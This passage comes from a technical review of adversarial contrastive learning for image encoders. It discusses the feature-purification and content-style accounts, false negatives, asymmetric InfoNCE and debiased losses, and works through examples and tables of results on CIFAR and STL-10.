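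Their main finding is that purification comes from the dissimilar pairs. Suppose the attacked image contains only the first building block and the comparison image only the second. The attacker wants to add a little of the second to make the two images look alike. If separate units handle the two building blocks, a closed gate blocks the change, but a unit that handles both lets it through. In a similar pair, neither view contains the second building block. Adding some to one view hardly matters, because the comparison multiplies it by zero.

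Theorem 5.2 puts this in terms of orders of magnitude. If r building blocks are present in each image, an attack of length ε raises the loss on similar pairs by about ε, whether or not the units are pure. On dissimilar pairs, the increase is of order

ε·r^(3/2)/d + ε·γ²·√d

where γ measures how strongly the hidden units tie absent building blocks to present ones. Purer units have a smaller γ.

One simulation used 10,000 hidden units and 1,000 building blocks, with about ten blocks present at a time. The attack raised the loss on dissimilar pairs from 0.74 to 0.83 when each unit responded to one building block, and from 0.74 to 0.99 when each responded to ten. The loss on similar pairs rose from 0.0005 to 0.0008 in both cases.

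The simulation fits the theorem's conclusion better than its assumptions. The theorem assumes that ties between two absent building blocks are of order γ², while ties between an absent and a present one are of order γ. When Xing and colleagues went from one building block per unit to ten, the average tie between absent and present blocks grew tenfold, so the average tie between two absent blocks should have grown a hundredfold. In their table, it grew by a factor of only 2.8. They still read the simulation as support for the assumption.

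### Is clean training enough afterwards?

Once the hidden units are pure, a classifier trained on clean images is also protected, because small attacks can affect only the building blocks that are present, whatever weights the classifier learns. Xing and colleagues state this as Proposition 6.1, which requires the downstream images to use the same dictionary M. For pretraining without attacks, the proposition shows only that some networks with the lowest clean loss are fragile, not that training must find one of them.

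*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for simplified transformers, which adapt to a new task from examples in their input. After adversarial pretraining, they are optimally robust on new tasks without further adversarial training, but they lose some clean accuracy. Standard pretraining doesn't make them optimally robust, even with unlimited data.

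Xing and colleagues tested inheritance on CIFAR-10 with frozen ResNet-18 encoders and PGD at radius 8/255:

| Pretraining data | Pretraining method | Linear classifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive, no attacks | Clean images | 89.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial contrastive | Clean images | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial contrastive | Attacked images | 80.7% | 46.2% |
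| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial contrastive | Clean images | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, with labels | Clean images | 64.9% | 10.8% |

Clean training preserves most of the robustness when pretraining used the same dataset, but less than half when pretraining used CIFAR-100. Either the two datasets need different dictionaries or the units are only partly pure.

The direct evidence for purification in these encoders comes from visualizations of first-layer filters, which contain fewer colours and simpler shapes after adversarial training. This suggests purification, but it doesn't show that deeper units respond to single features, or that simpler filters cause the robustness.

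Research on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, has produced mixed results. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), none of 1,000 attacks succeeded on a toy network with enough dimensions to keep all features at right angles. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in toy models. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the effect of adversarial training shifted towards fewer features on harder tasks and towards more features in larger networks.

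*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features altogether, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li hold that adversarial training cleans features without removing them. Neither result comes from contrastive pretraining.

### Content and style

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, use a causal model in which two independent variables produce each image, its content (such as the object shown) and its style (such as colour or framing). Only the content determines the label. Augmentation changes the style, and the attacker then perturbs the result. A good encoder should therefore relate an image to its attacked version in the same way regardless of style.

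To turn this into a training penalty, Xu and colleagues augment each image x in a batch to get a view xᵢ, and attack that view to get x̃ᵢ. They compute two similarities, one between x and x̃ᵢ and one between x̃ᵢ and xᵢ. For each kind, they take exponentials after dividing by t, and divide by the sum over the batch, so that every image gets a share of the total. Pᵢ(x) is the product of the image's two shares. For a second augmentation j, the penalty, called adversarial invariant regularization (AIR), is

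AIR = Σ over x of Pᵢ(x) · log( Pᵢ(x) / Pⱼ(x) )

The training loss is the usual adversarial contrastive loss plus half of this penalty and half of an earlier version of the penalty that uses no attacks.

Xu and colleagues argue that AIR makes both kinds of similarity independent of style. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because changes in one can offset changes in the other when the two are multiplied. In a batch of two images, suppose the first kind of similarity is (0.8, 0.2) and the second is (0.5, 0.5) under one augmentation, and the two kinds swap values under the other. The products are (0.4, 0.1) under both augmentations, so AIR is zero even though both kinds of similarity depend on style.

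AIR also doesn't require features to be stable under attack, because the shares stay the same if an attack lowers every image's similarity by the same amount. That stability has to come from the contrastive loss.

The measured gains fit this interpretation, since they are mostly larger for clean accuracy than for robust accuracy. The table shows results for linear classifiers trained on clean images, with and without AIR. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. DynACL, by Luo and colleagues, gradually weakens the augmentations, and STL-10 is another ten-class dataset.

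| Base method | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | CIFAR-10 | 78.27% → 80.03% | 37.39% → 38.89% |
| ACL | CIFAR-100 | 45.70% → 49.75% | 15.78% → 16.14% |
| DynACL | CIFAR-10 | 75.39% → 78.08% | 45.05% → 45.17% |
| DynACL | CIFAR-100 | 45.67% → 46.84% | 19.31% → 20.45% |
| DynACL | STL-10 | 69.59% → 72.30% | 46.49% → 47.66% |

Xu and colleagues repeated each classifier's training three times, with very similar results, but don't report how much results vary between pretraining runs. Some of the smaller gains could come from that variation.

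Independence from style should also help with common corruptions such as blur and noise, especially when the corruption is heavy. AIR does improve accuracy on corrupted images, but the gain shrinks as the corruption gets worse. For ACL on CIFAR-100, it falls from 4.71 points at the lowest severity to 1.85 at the highest. A general improvement in the features would explain this pattern at least as well as independence from style.

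### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most clearly on the role of negative (dissimilar) pairs. In Liu and colleagues' bound, robustness comes from keeping an image's clean and attacked views together. Xing and colleagues find that attacks on such pairs do almost nothing to purify the network, and that purification comes from the dissimilar pairs. In a 2020 ablation, Kim and colleagues trained against attacks that ignored the negatives. Robust accuracy was almost the same as with the full contrastive attack when the attacks used squared distance, but far lower when they used cosine similarity. The squared-distance result counts against the purification account. However, the training loss still contained negatives in every case, so a decisive test would have to vary the pairs in the loss as well as in the attack.

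The two explanations also have different implications for training the downstream classifier. If the units are fully pure, training it on clean images should be nearly enough. Under the margin argument, training on attacked images could help more, because the classifier can learn weights that avoid the directions in which attacks still move the features. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, training the classifier on attacked images added 6.9 points of robust accuracy. This favours the margin argument, although partly purified units could produce the same gain.

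The margin argument does not guarantee that robustness will transfer to a new dataset, since features that are stable on one kind of image may be unstable on another. Robustness should carry over if the new images share the old dictionary, according to the purification account, or if only the style changes, according to the causal account. AIR's gains under transfer give the causal account some support. When Xu and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has mostly the same classes, AIR added 2.59 points of robust accuracy to ACL, compared with 1.50 points on CIFAR-10. It added 1.36 points to DynACL on STL-10 and 0.12 points on CIFAR-10. But with pretraining on CIFAR-100, AIR added only 0.07 points to DynACL on STL-10, compared with 1.14 points on CIFAR-100.

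## How false negatives weaken robust features

In the purification account, dissimilar pairs make features robust, but some of those pairs are false negatives, meaning that both images belong to the same class. In ACL's batches of 512 images, about 102 of each anchor's 1,022 negatives are false on CIFAR-10, and about 10 are on CIFAR-100. SimCLR's largest batches on ImageNet contain about 16 false negatives per anchor if the thousand classes are equally common.

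*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* treats false negatives as unlikely when there are many classes, since a single negative has about a 1 in K chance of sharing the anchor's class when there are K classes. But training compares each CIFAR-100 anchor with views of 511 other images, and about 99.4% of anchors have at least one other image of their class in the batch.

False negatives also tend to count for more than true ones. In the gradient of InfoNCE, each negative has a weight proportional to exp(s/t), where s is its similarity to the anchor. As an illustration, suppose false negatives have a similarity of 0.7 and true negatives 0.1. The false negatives' share of the total weight is then:

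| Temperature t | CIFAR-10, 102 false negatives | CIFAR-100, 10 false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 80% |

### The same-class part of the risk

With one negative per anchor, the adversarial contrastive risk splits into two parts:

C(f) = (1 − τ)·C_diff(f) + τ·C_same(f)

C_diff averages the attacked loss over tuples whose negative comes from a different class than the anchor, and C_same averages it over those whose negative comes from the same class. Arora and colleagues introduced this split for clean training. It works unchanged under attack because the attacker cannot change the classes a tuple is drawn from.

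C_same is at least ℓ(0), the loss at a margin of zero. In the latent-class model, the positive and the false negative are independent draws from one class, so swapping them turns a tuple with margin m into an equally likely tuple with margin −m. Without an attack, the average loss on the two tuples is (ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m))/2, which is at least ℓ(0) for any convex loss, and an attack can only raise this average.

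Anything above ℓ(0) comes from spread within the class. If every clean image of a class had the same feature vector, the difference f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) would be zero, and the margin would stay at zero wherever the attacker moved the anchor. Otherwise, if attacks move the anchor's features by at most δ,

attacked C_same − clean C_same ≤ η · δ · E‖f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)‖

Here η is the steepest slope of the loss (1 for the hinge loss, 1.44 for the base-2 logistic loss), and the expectation is the average distance between two images of one class. An attack therefore magnifies the loss caused by existing spread within a class.

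For example, suppose dogs form two groups whose feature vectors have length 1 and are 60° apart. If the positive and the negative come from different groups, the margin is 0.5 when the positive is in the anchor's group and −0.5 when the negative is. The average base-2 logistic loss over these tuples is 1.04. If an attack lowers each margin by 0.5, the margins become 0 and −1, and the average loss rises to 1.45. The average hinge loss is 1 before the attack, the same as if all dogs had identical features, but the attack raises it to 1.5. Every image in these tuples is a dog, so the extra loss is unrelated to telling dogs from cats.

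The attacker can do this much damage only if it sees the whole tuple. In the smaller risk that Zou and Liu start from, the attacker knows the classes but not the particular positive and negative. Any perturbation that lowers one margin then raises the margin of the swapped tuple by the same amount. If the attacker can change margins by at most 0.5, it can at worst move them to ±1, which gives a logistic loss of 1.17 and leaves the hinge loss at 1.

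Putting the split into Zou and Liu's inequality shows how false negatives loosen it:

( C(f) − τ·ℓ(0) ) / ( 1 − τ ) = C_diff(f) + ( τ/(1 − τ) )·( C_same(f) − ℓ(0) )

With ten classes, the last term would add 0.05 to the bound if every same-class tuple looked like those in the example. The proof also implies that C_diff(f) alone is an upper bound on the downstream robust risk, so the last term only loosens the bound. It can't be removed from the training objective, however, because finding the same-class tuples requires labels.

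### Pushing a class apart

In the latent-class model, a tuple whose anchor, positive and negative are all dogs pulls the anchor towards one dog and pushes it away from another. The average loss over such tuples is lowest when all dogs have the same features, so false negatives don't train the encoder to push dogs away from each other.

In practice, the positive is a second view of the anchor's own photograph, so the symmetry disappears. Suppose two views of one photograph have a similarity of 0.9, and views of different dogs have a similarity of 0.3. When the negative is another dog, and so a false negative, the margin is 0.6 and the base-2 logistic loss is 0.63, below the model's minimum of 1. If the encoder raised the similarity between different dogs to 0.9, the margin would fall to 0 and the loss would rise to 1. Minimizing the loss on these tuples therefore favors keeping the representations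 of different dogs apart.

Two other papers describe similar problems. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports "class confusion" in supervised adversarial training, where a negative with the same predicted class as an image pushes that image towards the wrong class. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) argues that contrasting single images cannot capture the class structure of the data, because only views of the same image count as positives.

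### Where the attack goes

The weights in the table also affect the direction of the attack. To raise the InfoNCE loss, an instance-wise attack moves the anchor's features away from the positive and towards a weighted average of the negatives, including the false ones.

In the CIFAR-10 example at t = 0.5, if the anchor shows a dog, raising its similarity to the 102 other dog views by 0.2 increases the loss by 0.12. Raising its similarity to 102 cat views by the same amount increases the loss by only 0.04. The attacker therefore gains three times as much by making the dog look like other dogs, which wouldn't fool a classifier. If training left out the false negatives, the attacker would gain nothing by doing this, but could still increase the loss by 0.05 by making the dog look like the cats.

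This suggests that adversarial contrastive learning trains partly on attacks that no downstream classifier will face. That is a conjecture, and Kim and colleagues' ablation is evidence against it. Their squared-distance attacks ignored the negatives, so false negatives couldn't misdirect the attacks, yet training on them gave almost the same robust accuracy as training on the full contrastive attack. But ignoring the negatives also meant that the attacks no longer pushed examples towards other classes, and this loss could have cancelled out the benefit of avoiding false negatives.

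### Removing false negatives

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) attribute the adversarial vulnerability of ordinary contrastive encoders to false negatives. They argue that pushing the features of all images apart, including images of the same class, spreads the features evenly over the sphere. The classes then lie close together, and a small perturbation is enough to move an image across a class boundary.

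Most of the experiments involve no adversarial training. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with similar augmentations for each method, and the results are averages over five runs. With supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose the pairs, CIFAR-10 images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class. With the self-supervised version, they were only 1.19 times as far apart.

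To remove false negatives without labels, Gupta and colleagues drop any negative whose similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features improve. They also tested two existing removal methods, FNC and IFND:

| Pretraining on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
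| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| SimCLR with falling threshold | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% |

Gupta and colleagues report that their method closes up to 68% of the robustness gap, measured by the share of clean accuracy that each network loses under attack. Recalculating from the accuracies for two radii of each attack gives between 55% and 65%. The effect is substantial, but it was measured under weak or very small attacks. Under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255, both the supervised and the self-supervised networks had 0.0% accuracy.

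FNC and IFND also remove false negatives, and they raise clean accuracy more than the falling threshold does, but they improve robustness much less. This complicates the explanation, because better class structure doesn't seem to bring robustness automatically.

Results on ImageNet fit the argument about evenly spread features somewhat better than the idea that false negatives have a direct effect. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.25/255, SimCLR lost 94% of its accuracy, while a supervised network lost 79%. SwAV, which spreads features evenly but doesn't use a contrastive loss, lost 86%. BYOL, which uses no negatives, lost 77%. These networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

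Gupta and colleagues then added their removal method to RoCL and ACL, which provides a test under adversarial training. The last column here is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 86.0% | 40.8% | 47.4% |
| RoCL with removal | 87.9% | 43.1% | 49.0% |
| ACL | 86.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% |
| ACL with removal | 87.9% | 41.3% | 47.0% |

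Robust accuracy rose by 2.3 and 1.5 points, but clean accuracy rose by almost as much. The surviving share, which corresponds to the measure behind the 68%, hardly changed. Most of the gain under adversarial training therefore looks like a general improvement in the features. (The RoCL baseline is also far above the 26% to 30% that Luo and colleagues measured for frozen encoders, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

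### Why clean training tolerates false negatives

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that tuning the temperature improves clean accuracy about as much as correcting for false negatives does. They compared SimCLR with DCL and HCL, which adjust the loss for false negatives. Yu and colleagues later adapted both methods to adversarial training.

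| Method | CIFAR-10, t = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, t = 0.3 | STL-10, t = 0.5 | STL-10, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.10% | 92.19% | 81.05% | 87.91% |
| DCL | 92.00% | 92.09% | 84.26% | 88.20% |
| HCL | 92.12% | 92.10% | 87.44% | 87.46% |

Their explanation rests on an identity for the part of InfoNCE that involves the negatives:

t · log E[exp(s/t)] = max over Q of { E_Q[s] − t·KL(Q, Q₀) }

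Q₀ is the actual distribution of negatives, Q is any alternative, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from Q₀. Minimizing InfoNCE therefore trains the encoder against the worst mix of negatives near the actual one. The ideal mix, which leaves out the anchor's class, is also near Q₀. Its divergence from Q₀ is log(1/(1 − τ)), where τ is the share of negatives from the anchor's class. That is about 0.105 with ten equally common classes and 0.01 with a hundred. A lower temperature reduces the penalty for divergence from Q₀, so Q can differ more from it. This is consistent with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which Wu and colleagues used labels to vary the share of false negatives and found that the best temperature was lower when the share was higher.

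But this explanation is incomplete, because the worst mix gives the most weight to the negatives that most resemble the anchor. Many of these are likely to be false negatives, which the ideal mix gives no weight. Wu and colleagues themselves list the excessive weight on the hardest negatives as a weakness of InfoNCE.

The overlap theory suggests a simpler reason. It treats the negatives as a random sample that estimates the class averages in the mean classifier's softmax loss. The denominator of that loss has a term for every class, including the correct one. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of the sample are false negatives, and these estimate the correct class's term.

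Arora and colleagues were more pessimistic about adding negatives. In their bound for clean training, the penalty for spread within a class grows roughly in proportion to the number of negatives, k, divided by the number of classes, as long as k is much smaller than the number of classes. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and Wikipedia sentences, adding negatives stopped helping after a point, which they attributed to class collisions.

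### The best possible features

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove in Theorem 3 of *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* that, when false negatives are present, an encoder minimizes the clean contrastive loss if it maps each class to a single point and spaces these points evenly. This arrangement, known as neural collapse, requires classes that don't overlap and at least K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes. The theorem also assumes that classes are equally common, feature vectors have length at most 1, and positives are drawn independently from the anchor's class.

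False negatives raise the minimum loss but don't change which encoder attains it. In a synthetic test with three classes, the minimum was 0.39 with false negatives and 0.20 without them, and training reached the minimum in both cases. This conflicts with the first step of Gupta and colleagues' argument, in which false negatives spread individual images evenly over the sphere.

The choice of positives explains the difference. When Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues created each positive pair by adding noise to a single data point, the classes still collapsed if labels kept false negatives out, but not in unsupervised training. False negatives therefore appear to do little harm in this test unless the positive comes from the anchor's own image.

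The guarantee also disappears if training favours hard negatives, those most similar to the anchor. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues choose each negative with a probability proportional to exp(β·s), where s is its similarity to the anchor and β sets how strongly the choice favours hard negatives. Once the classes have collapsed, false negatives have a similarity of 1 and are the hardest. With a hundred classes and β = 5, about 61% of the chosen negatives would come from the anchor's own class, compared with 1% under random choice. Finding the best features in this case remains an open problem.

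Some hardness can still be worth the extra false negatives. On CIFAR-100, with positives chosen by label, setting the hardness parameter β to 5 or 10 raised accuracy by more than 40 points over random negatives. With random negatives, the class averages were confined to a few directions in feature space, and harder negatives spread them out. In unsupervised training, β = 5 came closest to neural collapse of the values tested.

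### Whether the tolerance survives an attack

None of these explanations was developed for attacked inputs, but part of the overlap theory's argument carries over to the latent-class model. Take any attacked image x′ of class y:

1. Averaging over positives replaces f(x′)·f(x⁺) with f(x′)·μ(y), the mean classifier's score for the correct class.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(f(x′)·f(x⁻)/t) over the negatives from class c is at least exp(f(x′)·μ(c)/t).
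3. With many negatives and equally common classes, the contrastive loss at x′ is therefore at least the mean classifier's loss there, once both use averages in the denominator.

This is true for every x′, including the most damaging one. For K classes and features of length 1,

attacked cross-entropy ≤ C(f) − log k + log K + b

where C(f) is now the InfoNCE risk with attacked anchors and k negatives. The term b covers the error from using only k negatives. A second-order expansion of the logarithm, with the standard limit on the variance of a bounded variable, shows that b is at most (e^(2/t) − 1)²/(8k), or 0.35 at t = 0.5 with 1,022 negatives.

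This bound, which isn't in the papers discussed here, avoids the factor 1/(1 − τ_k) that makes Zou and Liu's bound useless with so many negatives. But it is still loose. For an encoder that sends ten classes to evenly spaced points and ignores every perturbation, it gives about 1.04, while the true loss is 0.68. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so a bound of 1.04 doesn't guarantee any accuracy. The looseness now comes from the temperature and the finite number of negatives, not from false negatives.

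The result on neural collapse also extends to attacks. If an encoder maps every image of a class, and every allowed perturbation of it, to that class's point, its attacked risk equals the lowest possible clean risk. No encoder can do better, because attacked risk is never lower than clean risk. With InfoNCE, every encoder that reaches this minimum must be robust in the same way. In this idealised setting, false negatives therefore don't make the best features less robust.

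Such an encoder can exist only if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Luo and colleagues found that the standard contrastive augmentations of CIFAR-10 don't ensure this separation. The extension also needs independent positives, which actual training doesn't have.

When the positive pair is two views of one photograph, clean training depends on views shared between photographs to draw a class together. Attacks could interfere with this. If an attack moves the features of one dog toward a false negative, such as another dog, training then pulls the attacked view back to its own photograph. The encoder would learn to separate the two dogs more sharply in the same cases where a shared view might have linked them. No theorem shows that this happens, and removing false negatives yields only small gains in RoCL and ACL, which suggests that the effect on robustness is modest.

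Those gains may understate the harm from false negatives, because a similarity threshold removes only negatives whose embeddings are already similar to the anchor's. It misses images of the same class that training has pushed far apart. An experimenter could use CIFAR-10's labels to remove every false negative, first from the attack alone and then from the training loss alone. This would measure the full effect and show whether it comes from misdirected attacks or from the loss pushing images of the same class apart.

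## Asymmetric InfoNCE and the reweighting of negatives

Yu and colleagues argue that adversarial contrastive learning uses some wrong positives as well as false negatives. An instance-wise attack can move a view's features next to those of a different image, but training still treats the attacked view as a positive. It therefore pulls the clean view towards the attacked view while pushing it away from the other image, whose features are almost the same as the attacked view's. Yu and colleagues call this conflict identity confusion.

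Identity confusion is a separate problem from false negatives. It concerns single photographs rather than classes, so it could occur even if every photograph had its own class.

### The pull towards an attacked view

Yu and colleagues support their diagnosis with a diagram of the feature space and an informal argument about which views attract each other. They don't prove a theorem about it. The gradient of InfoNCE makes the argument more precise. Let z be the features of a clean anchor, a those of its attacked positive, and n̄ the average of the negatives' features, weighted by exp(s/t), where s is each negative's similarity to the anchor. If the features could move freely, a training step would move z in the direction

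( (1 − p)/t ) · ( a − n̄ )

where p is the positive's share in the softmax. With a single negative in the same place as a, the difference is zero and the anchor learns nothing from the comparison.

With many negatives, the loss pulls the anchor towards its attacked view much more strongly than it pushes the anchor away from the negatives near that view. Suppose the anchor is a dog, the attack has moved its other view close to a cat in representation space, and the temperature t is 0.5. If the cat has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and the other 1,021 negatives have a similarity of 0.1, the cat accounts for only 0.2% of the push. Even 102 cat views with a similarity of 0.5 would account for only about 20%, so the clean dog would still move towards the cats.

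How much harm this does depends on the class of the other image. If the attacked dog lands beside another dog, the pull brings two dogs together, which helps a later classifier. The earlier CIFAR-10 example suggested that the attack may well favour such cases. Yu and colleagues don't distinguish between images of the same class and images of different classes.

### Inferior positives

Their remedy is a generalized loss called asymmetric InfoNCE, or A-InfoNCE:

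L = −log [ λ⁺·exp(s_α⁺/t) / ( λ⁺·exp(s_α⁺/t) + Σᵢ λᵢ⁻·exp(s_α,ᵢ⁻/t) ) ]

The weights λ⁺ and λᵢ⁻ set how much each pair contributes to the loss, and α determines which member of a pair moves. Yu and colleagues use the loss in two ways. The first, "inferior positives", leaves all the weights at 1 and changes α.

To do this, they split the similarity of two feature vectors u and v into one-sided parts:

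s_α(u, v) = α·s(u → v) + (1 − α)·s(v → u)

Both parts equal the ordinary cosine similarity, but their gradients differ. The term s(u → v) treats v as a constant, so training moves only u, towards v. When u is clean and v is attacked, α is the clean view's share of the movement.

For example, the features might lie on a circle, with a clean dog image at 0°, its attacked view at 40° and a cat image at 50°. We ignore the negatives and assume that one training step brings the two dog views 10° closer together. The last column shows where the views would meet if training continued against the same attacked view.

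| α | Clean view after one step | Attacked view after one step | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 30° | 0° |
| 0.2 | 2° | 32° | 8° |
| 0.5 | 5° | 35° | 20° |
| 1 | 10° | 40° | 40° |

At α = 0.5, both views move equally, as in ordinary training. At α = 0.2, the attacked view moves much more than the clean one, and the clean view of the dog stays well away from the cat. At α = 1, only the clean view moves. Since training recomputes the attack at every step, the clean view could then keep following its attacked version towards other images.

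The full loss adds this asymmetric term to an ordinary contrastive loss on clean views:

L_IP = L(clean anchor, clean positive; α = 0.5) + γ·L(clean anchor, attacked positive; α)

where γ sets the weight of the attacked term. As printed, the formula applies the same split to the negatives, so α scales the push on the clean anchor as well as the pull. The direction in which the attacked term moves the anchor is therefore the same for every α. Lowering α reduces that term's influence on the clean features and leaves them more to the clean loss.

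Stopping gradients also complicates any theoretical guarantee. α changes the updates but not the value of the loss, so training no longer follows the gradient of that loss and may not end at a minimum. Even without stopped gradients, Zou and Liu's inequality wouldn't cover the loss as printed, because the anchor is clean in both terms. The inequality would apply only if the base method added a term with an attacked anchor, as RoCL does.

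### Adjusting α during training

Yu and colleagues expect identity confusion to fade as the encoder becomes more robust. They therefore raise α towards 0.5 as the distance d between the clean and attacked features falls:

α = α_min + (0.5 − α_min) · (d_max − d)/(d_max − d_min)

d_max is the average distance during a warm-up period in which α stays fixed. The user chooses α_min and d_min. For example, if α_min = 0.2, d_max = 1 and d_min = 0.4, a distance of 0.7 gives α = 0.35.

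The distance is an indirect measure of confusion because it captures how far the attack has moved a view, but not whether the view is now close to another image. Two attacked views of dogs that have moved equally far get the same α, even if one is in an empty part of the feature space and the other is close to an image of a cat.

### Hard negatives

The second use of A-InfoNCE changes the weights. When an attacked view of one image lies close to another image, the two form a negative pair with a high similarity. Yu and colleagues give such pairs more weight, so that training separates them more strongly. They take the weighting from HCL, the method for clean training that favours hard negatives:

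w = exp(s/t)

InfoNCE already contains exp(s/t), so with the extra weight each negative contributes exp(2s/t), as if the temperature were halved for negatives. At t = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.7 normally counts 3.3 times as much as one with similarity 0.1, but 11 times as much with the extra weight.

This reweighting also favours false negatives. In the same CIFAR-10 example, with similarities of 0.7 for false negatives and 0.1 for true negatives, the false negatives' share of the total weight rises from 27% to 55%. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a correction for false negatives.

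### Debiasing without labels

The correction comes from Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, who introduced DCL for training without attacks. They borrow an idea from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains classifiers from examples of one class and a pool of unlabeled data. The distribution of all images, p, is a mixture of images from the anchor's class, p⁺, and images from other classes, p⁻:

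p = τ·p⁺ + (1 − τ)·p⁻

Solving for p⁻ gives

p⁻ = ( p − τ·p⁺ ) / ( 1 − τ )

A learner without labels can't sample from p⁻. But it can sample from p by drawing any images, and approximately from p⁺ by using the anchor's positives. With k negatives and M positives, the average exponential over true negatives is therefore roughly

g = [ (1/k)·Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/t) − τ·(1/M)·Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁺/t) ] / ( 1 − τ )

and the debiased loss is

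L = −log [ exp(s⁺/t) / ( exp(s⁺/t) + k·g ) ]

The subtraction can make g negative, which could leave the logarithm undefined. Chuang and colleagues prevent this by replacing g with exp(−1/t) whenever it falls below that value. The true average can't be lower than this, because a cosine similarity is never below −1.

This clamp matters mostly at low temperatures. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it never takes effect if the negatives' similarities average at least zero. At t = 0.1, with the same similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 for the negatives and 0.9 for the positive, the average exponential over the negatives is about 112, and the correction subtracts 810. The clamp then sets g to 0.00005, so the loss is almost zero and the anchor contributes almost nothing to training.

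Chuang and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite sample. With t = 1, it is at most

( e^(3/2)/(1 − τ) ) · [ √(π/(2k)) + τ·√(π/(2M)) ]

For 1,022 negatives, one positive and τ = 0.1, the first part is about 0.20 and the second about 0.62. Using three positives lowers the second part to 0.36. Extra positives should therefore help more than extra negatives. In the clean experiments, even one additional positive noticeably raised accuracy on STL-10.

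With a single positive, debiasing raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26 points. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of another contrastive method from 73.58% to 74.6%. These gains depend on the settings, as Wu and colleagues showed that plain SimCLR with a better temperature is nearly as accurate as DCL.

### What the correction subtracts under attack

The formula for g assumes that positives are random images from the anchor's class, but Yu and colleagues use views of the anchor's own photograph, including attacked ones. Both choices distort the correction. In the CIFAR-10 example at t = 0.5, the true negatives' average exponential is 1.22. The estimate depends on which positive goes into the formula:

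| Positive | Similarity to anchor | Estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| Another dog | 0.7 | 1.22 |
| Second clean view of the same dog | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Attacked view of the same dog | 0.4 | 1.42 |

Clean views make the correction too strong, because two views of one photograph are more alike than two different photographs from the same class. The attack reduces a view's similarity to the anchor, so attacked views make the correction too weak. Mixing clean and attacked views could balance these errors, but the method does not guarantee it.

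The correction's subtracted term also pulls the anchor harder towards its positive, to make up for the push from false negatives. In the example, the pull grows by about two thirds for the clean view and by 17% for the attacked one. Inferior positives are meant to weaken the clean anchor's pull towards attacked views, so the two remedies partly counteract each other.

The hardness weights create another mismatch, because Yu and colleagues weight the negatives by exp(s/t) but give every positive a weight of 1. In the example, false negatives now contribute 1.64 to the average exponential, and the correction based on a clean view subtracts only 0.60, a little over a third of their contribution. If the implementation divides the weights by their average, the correction removes just over half.

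### A negative weight in the printed loss

The hard-negative loss of Yu and colleagues can't be used exactly as printed. Apart from the hardness weights, it sets the weights in A-InfoNCE to

λ⁺ = ( M − (M + k)·τ ) / ( M − M·τ ), λ⁻ = 1/(1 − τ)

With three positives, 1,022 negatives and τ = 0.1, λ⁺ is (3 − 102.5)/2.7 ≈ −37. A-InfoNCE multiplies the positive's exponential by λ⁺ in both the numerator and the denominator. If all three positives have a similarity of 0.9, the numerator is about −223 and the denominator, without hardness weights, is about 1,486. The fraction is therefore negative, and its logarithm is undefined.

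The formula for λ⁺ comes from substituting the debiased negatives into the denominator of InfoNCE and collecting the terms for one positive. λ⁺ is a valid coefficient in the denominator, but the numerator should keep a weight of 1. With several positives, the substitution also leaves terms for the others, which the printed loss omits. Keeping all the terms gives a denominator of about 1,028, a numerator of 6.05 and a loss of 5.1.

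The printed weight is positive only if τ is below M/(M + k), or about 0.003 in this example. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both fail this condition, though a dataset with a thousand equally common classes would meet it. The published conference version contains the same formula. Yu and colleagues' code builds partly on HCL's, so their experiments probably used a clamped loss like that of Chuang and colleagues. Their results are therefore evidence about some version of the method rather than the printed equation.

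### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

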